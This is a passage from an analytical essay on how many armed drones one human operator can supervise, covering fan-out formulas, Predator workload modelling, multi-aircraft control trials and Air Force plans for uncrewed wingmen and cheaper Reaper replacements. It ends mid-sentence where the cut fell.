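Aircraft per operator is the number of aircraft one person controls at a time. On an ordinary Reaper patrol it is one for the pilot and one for the sensor operator, but the two figures can differ. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) describes a Predator control station in which one pilot and four sensor operators controlled four aircraft. That station had four aircraft per pilot but only one per sensor operator. Reporting only the ratio of four could wrongly suggest that each camera got a quarter of an operator's attention.

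The commander who authorizes a strike is outside the control station, so the number of aircraft per commander can differ from the number per pilot. If four aircraft share a pilot but support four different ground forces, each commander still makes decisions about only one aircraft. A single commander with four fully crewed aircraft overhead has to make decisions about all four, and can become overloaded even though each aircraft has its own pilot and sensor operator.

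The number of aircraft one operator can oversee also depends on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) found in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that an experienced military operator could monitor the engines, data links and other technical systems of about 15 drones, but could run the missions and cameras of three at most. The paper describes control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next follows a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. If software takes over the inner two, the operator still has to manage the outermost.

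### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once, a measure that Olsen and Wood defined in *Fan-out*. Engineers usually estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again.

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

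While one aircraft flies unattended, the operator can attend to others. Dividing neglect time (how long an aircraft can fly unattended) by interaction time (how long it then needs attention) gives the number of other aircraft the operator can attend to in the meantime. Adding 1 for the original aircraft gives the fan-out, the total number one operator can oversee. If each aircraft can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others, so the fan-out is 6. An aircraft that needs constant attention has a neglect time of zero and a fan-out of 1.

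Each aircraft in this example takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time in every 12, so six aircraft would leave no free time. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four aircraft would keep this operator busy 67 percent of the time and five 83 percent, so by that threshold the practical limit is four.

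The formula also depends on what performance counts as acceptable, because neglect time ends when performance drops below a threshold that somebody has to choose. If a commander who wanted each aircraft checked every 10 minutes decides that every 20 is enough, the fan-out rises from 6 to 11 with the same software and operator. A higher ratio can therefore come from better automation or from a decision to accept less attention for each aircraft, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

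### Time spent waiting for the operator

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, pointed out that the original formula makes unrealistic assumptions. Aircraft must need help one at a time, and the operator must respond at once and always choose the right aircraft. In practice, aircraft have to wait. Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time to interaction time:

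fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 minutes of neglect, 2 of interaction and 2 of waiting, the result is 3.5, which rounds down to three aircraft. The original estimate, without the waiting time, was six.

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but the formula already counts that as interaction time. Even the revised figure is an upper limit, and does not predict how many aircraft a particular person will control well.

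Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer trainees. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each supervised four simulated armed drones sent to destroy enemy air defenses. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator revised the plans when threats or targets changed, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

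The participants used four versions of the software, with three people on each. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second showed it as a visual timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically when the simulation's rules allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by between 36 and 67 percent in the harder sessions, depending on the software. Most of the waiting occurred because operators failed to notice problems, such as when they forgot to fire at a target or let a drone fly into a threat area. These lapses accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

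More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. People who received suggestions about future busy periods became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed them immediately. The version that fired automatically did better, though it still lost 36 percent of its predicted capacity. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the experiment showed how a planning aid can become another demand on attention.

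The fourth version also had a drone fire unless the operator objected in time, whereas in the other three a drone fired only if the operator told it to. A veto is a sensible way to save the operator's attention on routine course changes, but when it applies to firing, an operator who is looking at another drone has in effect approved the shot.

### A workload model of Predator pilots

The most detailed public analysis of a pilot flying several Predators is a master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011). It simulated the mental load on a pilot in charge of one to four aircraft. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator, so only the number of aircraft per pilot changed.

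They used IMPRINT, an Army program that predicts workload. It divides a person's capacity into channels such as seeing, hearing, speaking, thinking and moving the hands, and scores each task's demand on each channel. It then adds up the scores, plus a penalty when simultaneous tasks compete. The penalty is largest when the tasks need the same channel. Repositioning a Predator on a quiet surveillance flight scored 13.4, but doing so while reading a chat message scored 32.5 because both tasks require the pilot's eyes.

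An earlier Air Force study of Predator crews supplied the list of tasks. Ten experienced Predator pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard then reviewed the model and estimated how long each task took and how often it came up. Messages arrived at random, three-quarters by chat and the rest by voice, and more often when a mission became busy.

McGrogan and Schneider simulated 12 hours of busy surveillance with one aircraft to find the point at which a pilot had too much to do. The work included tasks such as following a vehicle leaving a compound or watching over a firefight, which the pilots said took all their attention. The simulated workload stayed below 58.3 for 90 percent of the time, so they rounded this to 60 and called it the saturation threshold. They expected that a pilot above the threshold would have to postpone tasks or hand them to others, or the mission might suffer.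 The threshold is a reasonable benchmark, but nobody observed pilots failing at 60.

They then simulated shifts of roughly two and a half to four hours. In one set, all the aircraft were on quiet surveillance throughout, and in the other, one aircraft had a busy period of about half an hour.

| Aircraft per pilot | Time above 60, all quiet | Highest load, all quiet | Time above 60, one busy period | Highest load, one busy period |
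|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33 | 2.6% | 107 |
| 2 | 0% | 60 | 5.9% | 179 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 188 | 18.0% | 234 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 385 | 29.3% | 351 |

One or two aircraft in quiet flight were easy to manage, and the load was below 25 for 91 percent of the time. With two, the pilot had no task at all for nearly 35 percent of the shift. With four, the load was above the threshold for about 21 percent of the time even though nothing unusual was happening. Once an aircraft had a busy period, loads often went above 100. (The highest load of all occurred in a quiet shift because several routine tasks happened to coincide.)

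McGrogan and Schneider concluded that a pilot could manage three aircraft if all stayed quiet, but only two if one might become busy for half an hour. A longer busy period might make even two hard to sustain. They also wrote that most busy periods arise without warning during quiet surveillance, so a squadron could not assign three aircraft to a pilot only on flights it knew would be uneventful.

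The percentages for four aircraft, if anything, understate the load during the mission itself, because they include fairly undemanding changeovers. A pilot has to take over each aircraft separately at the start of a shift and hand it over at the end, which the Guard pilots estimated takes about 24 minutes per aircraft, including a systems check. In one simulated shift with four aircraft, changeovers took up 40 percent of the time. The load was above the threshold for 36 percent of the remaining time.

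Other simplifications make the workload estimates too high in some places and too low in others. The simulated pilot performs every task the moment it arrives, while a real one would leave a routine message for later, so the model exaggerates the highest peaks. But it assigns no workload to monitoring the aircraft or thinking ahead, so it understates how busy the pilot is between tasks. It also covers only pilots. Most importantly, the pilots confirmed that the model was realistic for one aircraft, but nobody checked its results for two, three or four against real flying.

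The thesis also ruled out strikes by a pilot who was controlling other aircraft. McGrogan and Schneider considered any divided attention during a weapon release an unacceptable risk to friendly troops and civilians. Their finding that one pilot can manage two aircraft therefore applies only to surveillance. Before a strike, the pilot would have to hand one of the aircraft to someone else.

Giving a pilot a second quiet aircraft might keep them alert. In a study of Predator operators that Tvaryanas cites, 92 percent reported "moderate" to "total" boredom, and their reactions slowed by 7 to 18 percent over an eight-hour shift. But the extra work would also take some of the time that pilots use to check their aircraft and prepare for what might come next, and the thesis could not establish how much of that time they could spare.

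### Experiments with missiles, cameras and several drones

In experiments, people have controlled far more than two vehicles when the vehicles required little input. In a study by Cummings and Guerlain that Tvaryanas summarizes, operators only had to assign new targets to missiles in flight, because the missiles flew themselves. The operators could manage 8 to 12 missiles but performed worse with 16.

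Air traffic controllers reach a similar limit. Tvaryanas cites one study in which controllers' awareness of the situation dropped sharply above 8 to 10 aircraft, and others in which they did significantly worse when monitoring 17 aircraft instead of 11. These figures overstate how many drones one operator can oversee, because every airliner has a pilot on board who is responsible for its safety.

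Watching video is much harder to combine with other work. Dixon and Wickens studied people controlling one or two simulated drones. According to Tvaryanas, the operators became so absorbed in examining a target that they did worse on their other tasks, even when automation did some of the work or they received spoken alerts. Barnes and Matz found much the same with an Army control station that let one person both fly a single drone and search for targets. The operators concentrated on the search and neglected the aircraft.

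Porat and colleagues studied experienced military drone operators in a laboratory set up like a control room. Five operators first monitored the health of five drones using a paper checklist. Checking one drone took about five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes. Colored warnings and a display of all the drones at once reduced the check to two minutes and let one person monitor ten drones. When each drone had a single warning symbol on a map, operators could monitor 15 to 17.

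The researchers next added graphs of how each reading had changed, and operators could then find the source of nearly every fault in under five minutes. But they spent more time investigating faults, so they could monitor only ten drones instead of 15 to 17. The earlier figure was higher partly because operators could find out so little about each drone.

In a test of the camera work, ten operators followed a car through a city more easily with two linked drones than with one. They kept at least one camera locked on the car 42 percent of the time with two drones, up from 31 percent with one. Many chose a wide view on one drone and a close view on the other. The second drone didn't give the operator anything else to watch, because both cameras served the same task.

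Ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each test lasted only four minutes and contained eight events, none simultaneous, but seven operators gave up before the end. In a later test, other operators used three drones to watch one building, with tools that could link cameras or make them revisit chosen points. They missed 3 percent of the vehicles leaving, while a team of three people without the tools missed 1 percent. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth drone.

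The three-person team also had trouble. It reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for one person, and needed 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. A single operator has some advantage when all the cameras cover one place, because that person knows what has already been reported, but the advantage disappears when the cameras cover different places.

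### Newer software and higher ratios

These experiments used software that is now at least ten years old, so their results are not limits on what an operator could manage today. Better automation lengthens neglect time. If the aircraft in the earlier example could fly alone for 30 minutes instead of 10, the basic formula would allow 16 of them. Two minutes of waiting per aircraft would reduce that to eight. The estimate therefore rises as software improves, but the delays caused by human attention subtract more aircraft from it.

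Recent research reports modest gains from software that advises the operator. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested an AI program that told people searching with several drones what to do next. On average, they believed they could manage 7.54 drones with its help, compared with 6.83 without it, an increase of about 10 percent. These figures measure confidence, which may not match what the operators could actually do. The program also gave them additional tasks, much as the planning aid had in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell.

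Screen design is also still a problem. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling groups of drones, notes that many existing systems split information between camera feeds, instrument panels and flat maps, so the operator has to combine it mentally. Larger fleets can increase workload and reduce awareness. Researchers still use fan-out to estimate how many drones a person can control.

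The highest ratios of aircraft to operators come from tasks unlike a Reaper patrol. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the US aviation regulator by the university group ASSURE, modeled one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones that flew independently. ASSURE also reviewed about 100 papers on controlling several drones and found no field studies with real aircraft on missions like those companies had in mind. Participants in the studies it reviewed generally had no aviation experience. The project ended with a list of questions for researchers to answer before the regulator could write rules. In November 2026 a person still needed a waiver to fly more than one small civilian drone at a time in the United States, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations.

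One person has supervised 100 robots in military field studies, though *GURU* reports that the workload repeatedly exceeded an overload threshold. Commanding a swarm is a different control problem, because the operator gives orders to the group and the machines coordinate among themselves.

High ratios of aircraft to operators are possible, and better software will probably make more of them practical. But when troops depend on a Reaper's live video and a person has to interpret it, that person can hardly look away, so each person can handle the video from only about one aircraft.

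### When two aircraft need attention at once

An operator may have enough time on average and still be unable to cope when two aircraft need help at once. Suppose each aircraft needs a pilot's full attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Four aircraft then take up only 40 percent of the pilot's time, well below the 70 percent limit, but two or more will need full attention at the same time about 5 percent of the time.

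| Aircraft | Average share of the pilot's time | Time per day when two or more need full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 40% | 75 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 2 hours 45 minutes |

Increasing the number of aircraft from two to six makes it more than ten times as common for two of them to need the operator at once, because each added aircraft can need attention at the same time as any of the others. This calculation underestimates how often that happens, because aircraft over the same battle tend to become busy together and one storm can affect several of them.

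In one run of the Predator model with two aircraft, one was following events on the ground while the other had an emergency. The pilot's workload never fell below the threshold of 60, and at times it was more than four times as high. McGrogan and Schneider wrote that the pilot would have to choose between failing the mission and possibly losing an aircraft. In four-aircraft runs with two such events, the highest workloads were about ten times the threshold.

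Pilots can reduce their workload by delaying tasks, switching rapidly between them, dropping some or delegating. In the Predator station with four sensor operators, the pilot could assign each of them a block of airspace in which to steer the aircraft. That works well on a quiet flight, but sensor operators do not have a pilot's training for emergencies.

Some tasks cannot wait. An aircraft can circle safely for several minutes while its pilot deals with another, but the people it was watching may leave in the meantime. According to the thesis, a busy pilot can easily put off reading chat, and for most messages this does no harm. But the screeners at Uruzgan used chat to report children in the convoy, and a pilot with a second aircraft in trouble might not have read that warning in time.

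### Handing an aircraft to a standby pilot

A squadron could keep another pilot ready to take over when one aircraft becomes too demanding. The Predator station for controlling several aircraft had a second pilot's seat for this purpose, and Tvaryanas reports that people who tested it thought busy missions might need two pilots. With a standby pilot, the squadron can give each pilot several aircraft during quiet periods and return to one pilot per aircraft during demanding ones. The standby pilot needs to be on site and free immediately, because the first pilot remains responsible for every aircraft until the transfer.

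The new pilot can fly the aircraft safely from the start but will not know much about the mission. A pilot taking over a Predator normally has a briefing of about nine minutes and a systems check of about eight. In an emergency there may be no time for either. McGrogan and Schneider warned that a standby pilot might then not know important details about the airspace or the troops below.

Studies of other handovers support the warning. In a 1959 experiment, air traffic controllers performed markedly worse in their first five minutes on duty. Following the traffic beforehand, either by working in parallel or by watching and listening, roughly halved the drop. A later study found that controllers made errors most often in the first 15 minutes after taking over. Tvaryanas found that Predator accidents involving operator error also tended to happen relatively early in a shift. Some drones have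 also crashed because the control station taking them over had the wrong settings.

Tvaryanas suggests that when one aircraft needs sustained attention, the operator should transfer it to a standby operator or a supervisor. This makes sense for an engine failure, which a specialist may handle better than the original pilot. But a pilot who has spent two hours watching people whom a commander may decide to strike should keep that aircraft and transfer the quiet ones. The standby pilot then has time to learn about the new aircraft, but the original pilot has to hand over several just as the situation on the ground is becoming urgent.

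A standby pilot also offsets some of the saving that justified the higher ratio. If every station controlling four aircraft has its own standby pilot, each station needs two pilots, and the ratio falls to two aircraft per pilot. Sharing a standby pilot among several stations requires fewer pilots, but two stations may need that pilot at the same time.

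## One crew flying several aircraft, from 2005 to 2026

In 2006, US Air Force pilots used the Predator station with a second pilot's seat to fly as many as three Predators at a time on missions over Iraq. This appears to be the only publicly documented case of one pilot flying several large armed drones in combat. The later attempts have all been tests, and the highest numbers of aircraft per operator exist only in plans.

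| Date | Setting | What one pilot controlled | Cameras per sensor operator | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Tests over Nevada | Two Predators, then four | One | No firing reported |
| 2006 | Combat sorties over Iraq | One or two Predators, later three | One | No firing reported |
| December 2023 | Special operations trial | Three Reapers for about 30 minutes | Three | No firing reported |
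| October 2026 | Flight test | An F-22 fighter and one uncrewed jet | No sensor operator | Simulated combat only |

### One pilot and four Predators

The Air Force called the station Multi-Aircraft Control, or MAC. A test unit used it to fly two Predators at a time on September 12 and 13, 2005, and four at a time on the next two days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. One pilot controlled all four aircraft, but each had its own sensor operator, so the four aircraft needed five people instead of the usual eight. The unit had spent six months preparing training and safety plans for the flights.

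The pilot was meant to engage a target with only one of the four Predators at a time, while the other three waited nearby. According to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, those three would fly near static targets. The pilot could then give one aircraft almost full attention, as long as nothing under the other three started to move.

The Air Force flew its first operational sortie with the MAC station in March 2006, in support of the war in Iraq. The 15th Reconnaissance Squadron at Nellis, in Nevada, trained its pilots on real missions. They started with one or two aircraft and were flying three by the time of the base's account, with four planned by January 2007. It is unclear whether anyone ever flew four over Iraq.

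Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Gates, the squadron's director of operations, said the station let the squadron fly more sorties per pilot. It also produced more sorties from each ground control station, and the number of stations was limited. That part of the 2006 case for MAC would weaken as the Air Force bought more stations.

The Air Force promoted MAC as a way to bring more firepower to a battle. Colonel William Coutts, whose wing ran the tests, said it could "dramatically increase Predator availability and lethality". But neither account includes a pilot launching a missile from the station. The record from Iraq is evidence that one pilot could keep several Predators on surveillance missions, but there is little evidence in it about whether the same pilot could safely carry out a strike.

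### Why the station fell out of use

By May 2009 the Air Force was back to one crew for each aircraft. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, told a Washington forum that flying one Predator with one crew from one ground control station was "a very Neanderthal way of operating". SatNews, repeating an Air Force Times report, quotes him as saying it was "achievable" for one crew to operate more than one Predator. He described this as something for the future, although the squadron at Nellis had done it over Iraq three years earlier.

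The Air Force does not appear to have published its reasons for dropping MAC, but the most likely one is that the missions changed. A pilot could leave three Predators circling over static targets, but commanders increasingly wanted aircraft to follow vehicles and protect troops under fire. The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a 25-year plan for remotely piloted aircraft, lists both among crews' critical tasks. The workload model of Predator pilots later put the limit at two aircraft if one might become busy, so a four-aircraft station would have been hard to use for such work.

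Training was another obstacle. The MAC pilots had needed months to work up from one aircraft to three, and the surges in patrols were already cutting into ordinary training. The squadrons with the most to gain from giving each pilot more aircraft are those short of pilots, and they have the fewest to spare for the extra training.

Schwartz's own explanation was that sensors came before automation. After the forum, Air Force Times asked whether the service would accept the automation a pilot would need to fly several drones. John Young, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, had criticized the Air Force for leaving automatic landing off the Predator. Schwartz denied that the Air Force was resisting automation. With troops "going through doors and windows", he said, "You put sensors on first." Better sensors helped those troops immediately, while automation mainly helped the Air Force use fewer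 pilots.

The service therefore met the demand for patrols by adding people. *RPA Vector* gives a total of 2,100 aircrew, intelligence staff and maintainers for remotely piloted aircraft in 2005 and projects 9,900 for 2017. The plan also mentions a "multivehicle" command and control program, which was due to take over the squadrons' operations centers from fiscal 2014. But much of the work it describes was to give crews better access to intelligence, and those crews still consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator.

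### Three Reapers for half an hour

Air Force Special Operations Command returned to the idea in 2023. On December 6, a pilot and a sensor operator from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three Reapers for about 30 minutes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They used new software, the AFSOC RPA Control Suite, which is meant to control different types of drone from one station.

The crew did only part of a normal mission. Ordinary ground control stations launched the three Reapers, passed them to the new system and later landed them. While in control, the crew moved the points the aircraft were circling, made a climb and a descent, and operated the sensors as on a typical surveillance flight. Major Lindsay Scott, who ran the command's work on autonomy, said the test had met "many of our objectives". The published objectives were the handover and basic control of the aircraft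 and their payloads, and did not include a strike.

The Cannon trial went further than MAC in making one sensor operator responsible for three cameras, whereas each Predator at Nellis had its own sensor operator. Half an hour of basic maneuvers cannot show whether that person could have followed three groups of people on the ground. In the laboratory, Porat and colleagues found that most experienced operators gave up on three separate surveillance tasks within four minutes.

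Six days later the same wing launched two small Altius-600 drones from a Reaper in flight. These drones can carry cameras, relay communications or serve as flying munitions. The wing added a crew member to control them, but may not need the extra person once the software matures.

Both flights belonged to a plan called Adaptive Airborne Enterprise, which has five phases:

1. Replace the old ground control stations with lighter ones that crews can use from a home base, a city or the back of another aircraft.
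2. Have one crew fly several Reapers.
3. Have one crew control several types of drone, from the small Raven to the Reaper.
4. Have one crew control formations of drones from mobile or remote sites.
5. Create intelligence units that combine drones with ground troops and with cyber and space specialists.

The first three phases were under way by January 2024. The command had two motives. Bauernfeind, its commander, thought a patrol took too many people. He put the number at more than 150 and said, "That doesn't seem too unmanned to me." He also wanted to prepare for war with an enemy such as China, which could shoot down Reapers and jam their communications. In such a war, a Reaper might stay back as a "capital ship" while smaller drones searched ahead. The smaller drones would let each crew see more, but would also leave more for somebody to interpret.

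Scott said that demonstrations in the summer of 2024 would improve control of several aircraft and payloads from one station, add autonomous behavior and transfer control to troops on the ground. Everstine reported in *USAF Special Ops Looking For UAS 'Swarm Carrier' For Autonomy Plan* that the command also wanted drones that could launch their own swarms. There appears to be no public account of one crew flying a full-length mission with three Reapers, or carrying out a strike while controlling them.

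Manufacturers have also made claims. In June 2026 the Israeli company Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several uncrewed aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The same month, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that the French company Thales had begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is supposed to let drones work together under one operator. In September FUSE, part of the Israeli company Elbit Systems, presented One2Many, a product for coordinating large numbers of autonomous air and ground vehicles from one place (Ρέκκας, 2026, *One2Many*).

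These announcements make it more plausible that several drones can be controlled from one console. They are weak evidence about staffing, because a company can demonstrate this control without a ground battle below, a suspicious vehicle to follow or a commander waiting for an answer.

### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's largest investment in this area puts the operator in another aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that accompany fighters and take orders from the fighter pilot. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one in flight for the first time, a YFQ-44A made by the American company Anduril.

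The pilot gave the drone "high-level tactical directives", and its software determined how to execute them. The drone performed maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The YFQ-44A has also taken part in separate live-fire testing over the Mojave Desert. When crewed fighters flew beside the two competing designs in the summer of 2026, the fighter pilots did not control the drones.

The October test involved one wingman, but the Air Force has planned for more. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of 1,000 wingmen, based on two for each of 500 advanced fighters. A pilot with two wingmen would be responsible for three aircraft, including their own. That is fewer than the four Predators of 2005, but the MAC pilot sat safely in Nevada and had four sensor operators. An F-22 pilot flies alone and may have to make a decision for a wingman while trying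 to avoid a missile.

Wingmen need far fewer operators than Reapers, partly because each operator controls more aircraft. A Reaper patrol also needs crews working in shifts, whereas a wingman flies only when its fighter does, and the fighter already has a pilot. In theory, the Air Force could add two wingmen to every fighter without adding any pilots.

The wingmen can also stay on the ground most of the time, because software doesn't need to practice. In May 2025, when the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred site for the first wingman unit, it said the aircraft would stay ready to fly but fly very little in peacetime. It expected the unit to need substantially fewer airmen than units with other aircraft. Most of that reduction comes from flying so little, so if commanders wanted wingmen in the air around the clock, as they did with Reapers, the Air Force would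 again need several shifts of maintainers.

By design, each wingman will get much less human attention than a Reaper does. This may matter less when the target is an enemy fighter, because nobody has to spend hours learning a family's routine before deciding whether a man is a combatant. It would be more worrying if the Air Force gave wingmen the Reaper's old job of striking people on the ground.

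The Air Force has moved faster on purchases than on tests. On June 17, 2026, nearly four months before the F-22 flight, it awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril for at least 150 wingmen by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that by September the service wanted at least 500 by 2032. At two per fighter, directing all 500 at once would take 250 pilots in the air, but it is still an assumption that a pilot can manage two in combat.

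### Reaper losses in the Iran war

The war with Iran gave the Air Force a more urgent reason to buy drones in large numbers. Reports in July 2026 put the losses at nearly 30 Reapers. By August 13 the total was 45, about a quarter of the Pentagon's fleet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*. Congressional researchers gave the same figure for Reapers in October, although their total for all US aircraft lost or damaged had nearly doubled since their previous report (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*).

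Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had destroyed at least a dozen Reapers in operations before that war. Anti-aircraft fire brought down some of the Reapers that the Air Force lost before May 2026, and drone strikes disabled others on the ground. The Air Force had 135 Reapers in May. If all the losses reported between July and mid-August were Air Force aircraft, it had roughly 120 left.

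The Air Force cannot order more of the same model, because General Atomics stopped making it in 2025. The company offers a successor, the MQ-9B, but it is also expensive and would still fly slowly within range of enemy missiles.

The losses left the Air Force short of aircraft, not crews. The staffing problem comes from the proposed remedy of replacing a small fleet of expensive drones with a large fleet of cheap ones.

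### The Massed Modular Aircraft

On July 7, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a cheaper armed drone. It argued that the military should accept losing some drones to enemy fire and buy enough to keep fighting. The aircraft had to carry at least 2,800 pounds and be able to take video cameras for the missions the Reaper flies today.

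The Defense Innovation Unit's *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026) also asks for "a one-to-many operator-to-UAS control ratio" (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). It lists the ratio under secondary attributes, alongside speed, electrical power and communications. It gives no number and doesn't specify whether "operator" means the pilot, the person watching the camera or both. It leaves many of the attributes open to trade-offs, so a company could in principle win with an aircraft that still needs its own crew.

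Cost is part of the reason for wanting more aircraft per operator. The document's first primary attribute includes "minimized total ownership cost", which normally covers the people who operate the aircraft. But the argument is mostly about surviving losses and overwhelming an enemy's defenses. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to "employ many aircraft at once", which would be difficult with a pilot and a sensor operator for each. It also wants the aircraft to taxi, take off, land and divert when communications are badly degraded, which requires automation however many operators the Air Force has.

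The planned fleet grew quickly. On September 3 Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernization officer, said the service intended to field at least 180 of the new aircraft at about $10 million each. Later that month Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set goals of 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032. The $10 million excludes sensors and weapons, while a Reaper's price of $30 million to $50 million depends partly on that equipment, so comparing the two prices overstates how much cheaper the new aircraft are.

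A fleet of 500 would be hard to crew in the traditional way. At four aircraft per patrol, it could support 125 patrols. At ten crews per patrol, those would need 1,250 crews, compared with 560 for the 56 patrols of May 2026. The Air Force might not fly that many patrols. Niemi said it was considering aircraft with shorter service lives, and it could store many of them to replace those that enemies destroy. But if commanders ask for as much surveillance as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Air Force will have to find more crews, give each crew more aircraft or refuse some requests.

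The ratio also depends on which of its two main jobs the aircraft is doing. The Air Force wants it to carry long-range missiles, including an anti-ship missile, and Aviation Week's *MQ-9 Replacement Opens Door To Futuristic Air War Concept* describes swarms of cheap aircraft launching such missiles. An operator could plausibly manage several aircraft that only have to reach a launch point, because other people would find and choose the target. If the aircraft flew the Reaper's missions instead, somebody would still have to interpret the video from each one.

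Colonel John Dayton, who manages the Air Force's purchases of surveillance aircraft, said the MQ-9's replacement might fly alone or in a swarm. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force to begin concept refinement of MQ-9 replacement* (2026), he wants it to use the common standard for autonomy software that the service developed for its drone wingmen. He said engineers would have to look specifically at surveillance "to make sure that the features are all there".

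On December 5 the Air Force announced contracts for initial designs. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026) names the winners as Anduril, Chaos Industries, General Atomics, Grid Aero, Otto Aerospace, Shield AI and Swarm Aero. The Defense Innovation Unit has set aside $150 million for prototypes, with a design review in early 2027 and flight tests in late 2028.

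That leaves little time to learn how many aircraft an operator can handle. The Air Force plans to request money for its first purchases in fiscal 2028, which ends just before the prototypes are due to fly. The Defense Innovation Unit, however, says future funding will depend on the results of the prototype program. To have 100 aircraft deployed by the end of 2029, the Air Force would have to build them within about a year of those first flights. It would also have to decide how many crews to train before it had much experience with one crew flying several aircraft.

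## How many posts a higher ratio saves

In the briefing *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, the US Air Force's intelligence chief and Colonel Eric Mathewson of its drone task force projected that 50 Reaper patrols would need 570 pilots under the existing system and 250 if each pilot flew several aircraft (Deptula, 2009). That would save 56 percent of the pilots but only about 4 percent of all the people the patrols need.

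### The 2009 projection

The projection allows ten pilots for each patrol under the existing system. Seven more aircraft are always flying to or from their patrol areas, and each also needs ten pilots. With multi-aircraft control, one pilot could fly up to four aircraft. Each control station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with spare capacity for surges.

| | Existing system | Multi-aircraft control | Multi-aircraft control, half the patrols automated |
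|---|---|---|---|
| Date given | 2011 | 2012 | To be determined |
| Pilots flying patrols | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Pilots for aircraft in transit | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilots monitoring automated patrols | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 570 | 250 | 150 |
| Saving compared with 570 | | 56% | 74% |

The briefing gives the saving with automation as 64 percent, but a cut from 570 pilots to 150 is a saving of 74 percent. A 64 percent saving would leave about 205 pilots. The pilot numbers add up, so the percentage is probably a mistake.

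The automated patrols would get very little of a pilot's attention. If it takes ten pilots to fill one seat around the clock, as in the rest of the projection, only two or three of the 25 monitoring pilots would be on duty at once, each watching about ten aircraft.

Two months earlier, the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) had given a more cautious estimate, that multi-aircraft control would cut the operators needed for transit by up to 40 percent. A 40 percent cut to the briefing's 70 transit pilots would save 28 people, or 5 percent of the 570. An aircraft in transit follows a planned route and has nobody to watch, so its pilot can fairly easily look after another. Most of the 56 percent saving depends on pilots also dividing their attention between aircraft on patrol.

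### Why each extra aircraft saves less

A hundred aircraft need 100 pilots on duty if each pilot flies one, 50 if each flies two, 33 if each flies three and 25 if each flies four. Giving every pilot a second aircraft saves 50 pilots, adding a third saves 17 more, and adding a fourth saves only 8 more.

McGrogan and Schneider describe a simulation of these savings in their thesis on Predator pilots. It modeled aircraft through launch, transit, quiet and busy missions, emergencies and recovery, and counted the pilots in use. A pilot could fly several aircraft on quiet missions but only one on a busy mission. Two aircraft per pilot reduced the number of pilots by 45 percent, three by 60 percent and four by 67 percent.

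The simulation set no limit on workload. The workload model in the same thesis allowed only two aircraft per pilot if one of them might become busy, so the thesis supports a saving of at most 45 percent for ordinary patrols.

The saving also depends on how many aircraft need a pilot of their own. If pilots share all the others equally, then:

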